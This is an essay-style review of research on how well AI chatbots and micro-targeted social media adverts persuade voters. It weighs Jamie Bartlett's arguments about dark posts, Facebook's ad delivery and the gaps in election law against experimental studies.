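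In this benchmark, the instruction to use information made Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok more persuasive, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5. A campaign would have to test its own model rather than rely on a general rule about facts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against stronger opponents. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The chatbots out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

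The chatbots' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only matched debaters they had coached. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

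Five to ten months later, however, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that talked to voters in winter would have little of that effect left by autumn.

### What personal data adds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They put a participant's starting opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with people's attitudes and characteristics such as age, gender, ideology and party, and used the same information to choose replies. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point.

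Some earlier experiments had given much more support to personalisation. Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to match messages to people's psychological profiles. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated the matched messages as more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies of a possible "manipulation machine" that would fit political adverts to personality without human help. The matched adverts were more effective, though the effect on any individual was small, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

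Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had demographic information about the people it debated, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human opponent without that information, enough to turn an even chance into about 64%. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. There is plainly no such consensus, and the figure combines the advantage of having the data with any advantage of being a machine.

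Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on political issues with and without data about the reader. Both kinds persuaded people, and the difference between their effects was not statistically significant. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

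Much of this disagreement arises because studies compare personalised messages with different alternatives. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. A study that compares matched messages with mismatched ones may therefore be measuring the harm done by a bad match. The commercial figures in the Demos report have this weakness, because the comparison group included mismatched adverts.

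Matz and colleagues relied partly on people's own ratings of persuasiveness, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely track a message's real effect. But that objection doesn't refute Matz's findings on willingness to pay or donate.

The conversation itself may explain why personal data adds so little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. A voter arguing about immigration soon reveals what bothers them, and the chatbot can respond to that without data on their shopping or party. But this can't explain Hackenburg and Margetts's result, since their readers only read messages and had no conversation.

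The studies also used different kinds of data. Matz and Simchon used psychological traits, while the studies with the weakest results mostly used demographics and political views. The largest trial therefore did not test the use of personality and mood that Bartlett forecast, and better profiles might still make messages more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that testing one model with one way of prompting it could not settle the question, and expected future experiments to find some advantage.

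On present evidence, Bartlett and his co-authors were right about machine-written persuasion, and the evidence especially supports their brief remarks about chatbots that reply to voters. They were also right to expect constant testing to improve the messages. But the book gives too much weight to personal profiles. A party could get most of the benefit knowing only what a voter types to a chatbot. Similarly, Tappin and colleagues found that matching messages to one trait worked as well as matching them to several.

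### From persuasion to votes

None of these experiments measured votes. The nearest evidence on behaviour comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic.

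Signing a petition takes far less effort than voting, but the result raises a problem for the rest of this research, because the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing a chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

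If voting works the same way, a campaign would gain from identifying its lukewarm supporters and sending the chatbot to them. That is micro-targeting rather than personalisation, and it is close to what Alamo's analysts did with the man who had bought a Ford and stopped voting.

The campaign would still have to get people to talk. Participants in these experiments were paid to take part, unlike voters. Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people through adverts on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes nationwide.

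In one study, researchers put the cost of a chatbot at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video adverts. This comparison heavily favours the chatbot because it assumes that a chatbot works as well outside a survey as inside one, whereas an advert keeps only 1% of its effect. The typical expert they consulted thought that adverts would keep 14%, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but that doesn't make voters more willing to start a conversation with them.

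Voters may also resent the approach. In early 2026 Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. When the campaign used an AI chatbot instead of a person, people found the contact less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it, both by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were no less willing to take part. Chen and colleagues had found that a chatbot persuaded people equally well whether it called itself a human or an AI, so using one may damage a campaign's reputation without weakening its arguments. However, people in the 2026 study only imagined being contacted, and they might react differently to a real campaign.

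Campaigns may not need adverts to recruit people. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Their experiments can't show how well this works on a voter who did not ask for the message and can ignore it.

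Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without a campaign's invitation. In those conversations, influence would belong mainly to the companies that build the models and decide which positions they will produce arguments for. Facebook has the same kind of power in Bartlett's Florida example.

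## What private messages do to public debate and election rules

Bartlett's worry about public debate does not depend on adverts or chatbots having changed any election result. In *Software Wars* he starts from the way parties have traditionally won elections, by offering broad programmes that hold together a large alliance of people with different interests. He takes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama the idea that these programmes let those people shape policy together instead of splitting into squabbling interest groups. Broad programmes also help the losing side accept defeat, because it might win next time.

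With personal data, campaigns do better to find the one thing each voter cares about and "zero in on that". Voters then no longer know what the campaign is telling other people. Bartlett concludes that the common debate breaks up into "millions of private ones", and that nobody can hold a politician to account without a single set of promises that everyone can see.

Bartlett's conclusion rests on reasoning and can't be tested, but it is sound up to a point. Journalists and opponents find it harder to check a pledge that only a few thousand people saw. But in his magazine article, Bartlett asked that everyone get the same message "or at least" know what others are getting. A campaign that published all its messages could meet the second condition however finely it targeted them. On his own account, then, most of the harm comes from secrecy. Private adverts would also have to crowd out the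 public campaign to do the damage he describes, because candidates who send them still give speeches, publish manifestos and appear in televised debates.

The argument also depends on campaigns dividing voters into small groups, telling those groups different things, and gaining by it. Bartlett's examples do little to show that this happens. The advert for working mothers had a softer tone than Trump's other adverts, but Bartlett doesn't report any pledge in it that other voters didn't hear. He also asks how voters can know they are getting "the real Trump" when Hong wrote many of Trump's Facebook posts. That is a fair question about authenticity, but politicians have long used speechwriters, and anyone could read those posts.

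### How finely campaigns target

Until September 2022, outsiders could only guess at campaigns' targeting from the adverts they ran. Meta then gave approved researchers a dataset of the settings that political advertisers had chosen. *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (2024) uses it to describe 2.5 million adverts by 54,000 advertisers, in 113 national elections across 95 countries. Targeting was common everywhere and among parties of every ideology, but campaigns most often spent their money on adverts with only one targeting criterion.

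Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023) had presented early figures from the same project. They counted each setting that narrowed the audience as one criterion, so an advert for people aged 18 to 25 in particular cities who had a particular interest had three. The median share of a budget spent on adverts with at least one criterion was 80%. It was 38% for adverts with exactly one and 22% for adverts with two. Location was the most common criterion, followed by traits such as age and gender. Interests and lists of people the campaign already knew were much less common.

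Campaigns in richer countries, and in countries with proportional representation, spent more on targeting that combined several criteria. Votta and colleagues calculated that 37% of spending in EU elections, or €5.3 million, would have fallen under a draft European rule against combining more than four categories of personal data. Fine targeting therefore made up a substantial minority of spending in Europe, though *Who Do Parties Target?*, a later chapter using the same data, concludes that most campaigns used simpler methods than the public debate assumes.

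In 2022, Australian parties targeted voters by place but by little else. According to *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025), about 85% of adverts were aimed at a single region, but a similar share went to adults of every age, and fewer than 5% went to only one gender. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so parties there have less reason to look for supporters who might not otherwise vote.

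A British example in Bartlett's article also looks more like mass advertising than he suggests. As evidence of how precisely Facebook can target voters, he quotes the company's boast that the Conservatives reached 80.65% of its users in the key marginal seats in 2015. The party had chosen the seats carefully, but it reached most Facebook users within them.

These findings count against the picture of millions of private debates, but they don't rule out a smaller version of the problem. A party could still make incompatible promises to pensioners and students by targeting voters on age alone.

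### Whether different groups hear different things

Researchers have much less evidence about what the targeted adverts contain. Haßler and Kruschinski, who study political communication, wrote in a conference abstract that little is known about how parties tailor the content of these adverts to the audience.

Bartlett claims that politicians campaign on more polarising subjects when the forum isn't public, and some of the best evidence for this is older than Facebook advertising. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, describe a study by the political scientists Hillygus and Shields, who analysed campaign letters that a random sample of Americans had logged. Candidates were more likely to raise divisive social issues in the letters than in television adverts. Candidates were already campaigning this way by post, and Bartlett himself mentions that the Republicans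 boasted of a complete mailing list of voters in the 1890s.

The oil company Exxon provides the clearest example of contradictory adverts on Facebook. The Markup's *How Facebook's Ad System Lets Companies Talk Out of Both Sides* (2021) found 18 Exxon adverts aimed at liberals and 15 aimed at conservatives, many of which implied opposite attitudes to the urgency of climate change. Exxon was one of a handful of companies it found doing this. A candidate could use the same tools but would risk more, since voters can vote against them.

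Capozzi (2025), in *The direct democracy paradox*, studied 40,000 political adverts that ran on Facebook and Instagram in Switzerland between 2021 and 2025. He found the parties "talking past each other", with each promoting the issues it was known for and avoiding the ones they shared. A machine-learning model could accurately identify the party behind an advert from its topic and audience alone. A Swiss voter who saw only one party's adverts would therefore get a lopsided idea of what the election was about. These are differences between parties, though, and each party could still have been telling all its voters the same thing. The study therefore supports Bartlett on the loss of a common debate, but gives little evidence on whether politicians make promises they can later deny.

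### Whether private promises pay

Hersh and Schaffner tested how voters respond to a promise meant for somebody else. In October 2010 they told 2,500 Americans about a congressional candidate called Williams, describing him at random as a Democrat or a Republican. Williams had promised to work hard for one of four groups, also chosen at random: the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. People then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for him.

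Williams scored close to 50 when he championed the middle class, which most Americans think they belong to, and usually about 30 when he championed a narrower group. People outside the narrower group rated him lower, and people inside it mostly didn't rate him higher. The exception was his appeal to religious conservatives, which earned him an average of 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat. Born-again Christians liked the Republican better when he appealed to religious conservatives than when he appealed to the middle class.

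Hersh and Schaffner's *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013) reported several such experiments with similar results. Voters rarely preferred a targeted appeal to a general one, and those who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains.

This is a problem for Bartlett's argument, though it supports him in one respect. If outsiders punish a narrow promise, a campaign that makes one has a strong reason to hide it from them, as he fears. But if insiders hardly reward the promise, the campaign has little reason to make it. Targeting errors would weaken that reason further, because a campaign with models as unreliable as Cambridge Analytica's would send many promises to the wrong voters. However, the experiments used one-line descriptions of an unfamiliar candidate, and a polished advert about an issue the voter cares deeply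 about might be more effective.

Bartlett also predicts that targeting may favour politicians with the fewest ideas and a talent for vagueness, because someone who makes "hundreds of contradictory statements" gives people like Hong more material to package for each audience. In survey experiments by Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), a nationally representative sample of Americans chose between candidates whose positions were more or less precise. Vagueness did not put voters off on average, and may have attracted them. When the candidates had no party label, vagueness appealed to people who were comfortable with risk or unsure of their own views.

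So Bartlett is right that vagueness can help a candidate. But in these experiments it helped without any targeting, because everyone could read the same vague statement and hope it meant what they wanted. Contradictory promises are riskier, since they work only while each audience doesn't learn what the others were told. To confirm his prediction, researchers would have to show that candidates have become vaguer or less consistent as targeting has spread, which these experiments didn't test.

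### How Facebook chooses the audience

Campaigns decide only who is eligible to see their adverts, although Bartlett writes as if they decide who actually sees them. A budget seldom covers everyone in the target audience, so the platform holds an automatic auction each time a user is about to see an advert. It chooses the advert based on what advertisers will pay and how relevant it expects each advert to be to that user. Researchers call this second stage ad delivery.

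Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, ran political adverts on Facebook to find out what its delivery algorithm does. They copied one advert from Donald Trump's campaign and one from the campaign of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the Democratic nomination, and added a neutral one that encouraged people to vote. They ran all three at the same time, with the same budget, for the same lists of registered voters in North Carolina. Facebook tells advertisers where their viewers live but not which party they belong to, so the researchers arranged the lists to make location a proxy for party.

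Democrats made up almost 70% of the people who saw the Sanders advert, 47% of those who saw the neutral one and less than 40% of those who saw Trump's. The adverts differed only in their content and the website they linked to. The researchers found no significant difference when they repeated the test on lists of political donors, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about those people to predict what they would find relevant.

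Price was part of the reason. In a test on users whom Facebook had classed as conservative, showing the Sanders advert a thousand times cost $15.39, compared with $10.98 for the Trump advert. On the first day, the Sanders advert reached 4,772 of these users and the Trump advert reached 7,588. Trump's adverts were at a similar disadvantage among liberals.

Users might have caused this skew by ignoring adverts from the other side, so Ali and colleagues ran another test to rule that out. Their adverts looked identical to users and led everyone who clicked to the same voter-registration information. But when Facebook's software checked the link, it found a copy of Trump's website, a copy of Sanders's website or a neutral page. Delivery was still skewed, and reaching the same number of conservatives cost one and a half times as much when the software found the Sanders copy. Facebook was therefore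 deciding partly in advance which users should see adverts for which politician.

The researchers spent only about $13,700, and the skew tended to be smaller with larger audiences, so the effect on a big campaign may be weaker. Evidence from real campaigns also suggests a skew but is harder to interpret. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed over 110,000 adverts from the 2024 European Parliament elections, looking at those that didn't target either gender. After they allowed for content, timing, country and age targeting, the gap between male and female shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties than for others, or about three extra men in every hundred viewers.

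The algorithm may explain this, but a populist party would produce the same pattern if it aimed its adverts at a mostly male interest or a mostly male list of supporters. Studies that infer a party's strategy from its audience have the reverse problem, because some of what looks like strategy could be Facebook's doing. Capozzi found that the Swiss People's Party, on the nationalist right, reached an unusually male audience and the Greens an unusually female one. Stuckelberger and Koedam (2022), in *Parties' Voter Targeting Strategies*, found that left-wing parties' adverts reached more women and green parties' adverts more young people.

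Work by Ali and colleagues strengthens Bartlett's case. A party that wants to present one broad programme to the whole electorate has to pay extra to reach people who disagree with it, so its supporters may be the only ones who hear it. But the work also undermines the obvious remedy, which is for a law or a company to force campaigns to choose wide audiences. The platform would then have more say over which people within those audiences see the advert.

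### The case for targeting

Bartlett concedes in his article that there are "benefits to receiving messages that appeal to you", but doesn't pursue the point. The Demos study leaves the benefits out because the regulator had asked about privacy risks. They deserve more attention, since most people have limited patience for politics, and a parent may learn more from a thirty-second message about childcare than from a party's entire manifesto.

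Targeting can also bring in voters whom campaigns used to miss. Parscale told CBS that Facebook let him reach places he would never have got to with television adverts. But Votta and colleagues found that parties mainly used targeting to reach their core supporters, and that "interest in politics" was the most popular detailed category, so people who pay little attention to politics could hear even less about it.

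The benefit to small campaigns is easier to document. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that more than ten times as many state-level candidates in America advertised on Facebook as on television. A candidate who could never afford a television slot can spend a few hundred dollars advertising to voters in one town. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* that campaigns also no longer have to build their own voter profiles, because Facebook sells access to profiles it has already made.

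This complicates Bartlett's prediction that power will pass to those with the most money and the best data. Money still helps, and Votta and colleagues found that older parties seemed more likely to micro-target than newer ones. But owning data matters less when every party can rent it, and Bartlett and colleagues themselves expected the most advanced techniques to become available to all parties. The companies that rent out the data benefit more reliably than the parties do. Meta and Google received more than 99% of spending on digital political adverts, according to the University of Amsterdam (2024).

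### Dark posts and election law

Bartlett describes election law as "weak and dated", designed for mass broadcasting and door-to-door canvassing. Its rules mostly depend on someone noticing a breach. British law forbids candidates from making false claims about each other, and if a candidate does so in a broadcast or on a poster, the opponent will soon challenge it. A canvasser can lie in private, but only to one household at a time. Dark posts let a campaign reach millions of people while showing each advert only to those least likely to complain.

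In the Demos study, Bartlett and colleagues expected parties to run thousands or perhaps millions of automatically adjusted messages, which could overwhelm a regulator even if it had access to them all. They advised regulators to work out how to store and share these messages, potentially with the public, so that people could check them reliably. In the book's epilogue, *20 Ideas to Save Democracy*, Bartlett also wants governments to update election law.

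Facebook opened its ad library in May 2018, shortly after the book came out, and Google followed that summer. Both were trying to head off legislation in the United States. Political adverts on these platforms are no longer fully hidden, since a journalist or a rival can look them up in the libraries. This largely meets Bartlett's condition that people should at least be able to find out what others are seeing.

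Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues (2022), in *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising*, examined more than 800,000 adverts from the 2020 American election and found the platforms' advert libraries noisy and incomplete. Google disclosed the age, gender and location that advertisers targeted, while Facebook disclosed the age, gender and state of the people who saw each advert. Neither disclosed both the targeted and the actual audience, so outsiders couldn't separate the effect of a campaign's targeting from that of the platform's algorithm. In May 2022 Facebook added summaries of each advertiser's targeting, but these cover only the last 7, 30 or 90 days.

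American broadcasters face stricter rules. They must keep public records of what each candidate paid and charge competing candidates comparable rates. A television station that charged Sanders 40% more than Trump to reach the same viewers would risk a penalty from the regulator, whereas Facebook's auction did this automatically to Ali and colleagues' adverts.

The platforms have also restricted targeting. Twitter banned political adverts in 2019, though it later let them back, and Google limited political advertisers to targeting by age, gender, location and the content people were viewing. Facebook kept far more options. In January 2022 it removed categories that referred to politics, race, religion and other sensitive subjects, but advertisers found substitutes. Sapiezynski and colleagues examined over 22,000 accounts that ran political adverts in the five weeks before that year's American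 midterm elections. Both sides had spent millions of dollars including or excluding people by interests that sound harmless but correlate closely with party or race. An interest in country music, for example, mostly picks out white users.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising requires a person's explicit consent before anyone uses their data to target them, and bars the use of data revealing ethnicity, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It covers delivery as well as targeting, so it at least addresses the problem that Ali and colleagues found. It does not ban micro-targeting outright, but Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU in 2025. Their withdrawal removed a great deal of crude, harmless targeting along with the fine-grained kind, and took away the cheapest form of advertising from small parties that can't afford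 much else.

Britain made a smaller change with the Elections Act 2022, which requires campaigners to put their name and address on digital adverts, much as they do on leaflets. Voters can then see who is behind an advert, but not what the same campaign is showing their neighbours. The Act doesn't set up a public archive of adverts, which campaigners for reform want the law to require. Such an archive would be more useful if it recorded both the audience a campaign targeted and the audience its adverts reached. It would also need to cover chatbots, which can make a different promise in every conversation without running an advert.

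### Fragmentation without adverts

Much of the division that Bartlett describes in *Software Wars* did not depend on paid targeting. Labour's supporters in 2017 shared their own videos in tightly connected groups. In America, thousands of radical-right websites linked to one another in what the academic Jonathan Albright called a "micro-propaganda machine". After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Russian accounts posted inflammatory material on both sides of the gun control debate.

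Banning political adverts may change little. TikTok doesn't accept them, yet Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected more than two million political videos from the platform around the 2020 election. Influencers made many of these videos, and some of the influencers had direct links to political organisations.

These videos are public, so if a politician contradicts himself in two of them, somebody will probably notice. That makes them less of a threat to accountability than dark posts were. They may be a greater threat to common debate, because the platform shows each user a different set and ad libraries don't record which videos it showed.
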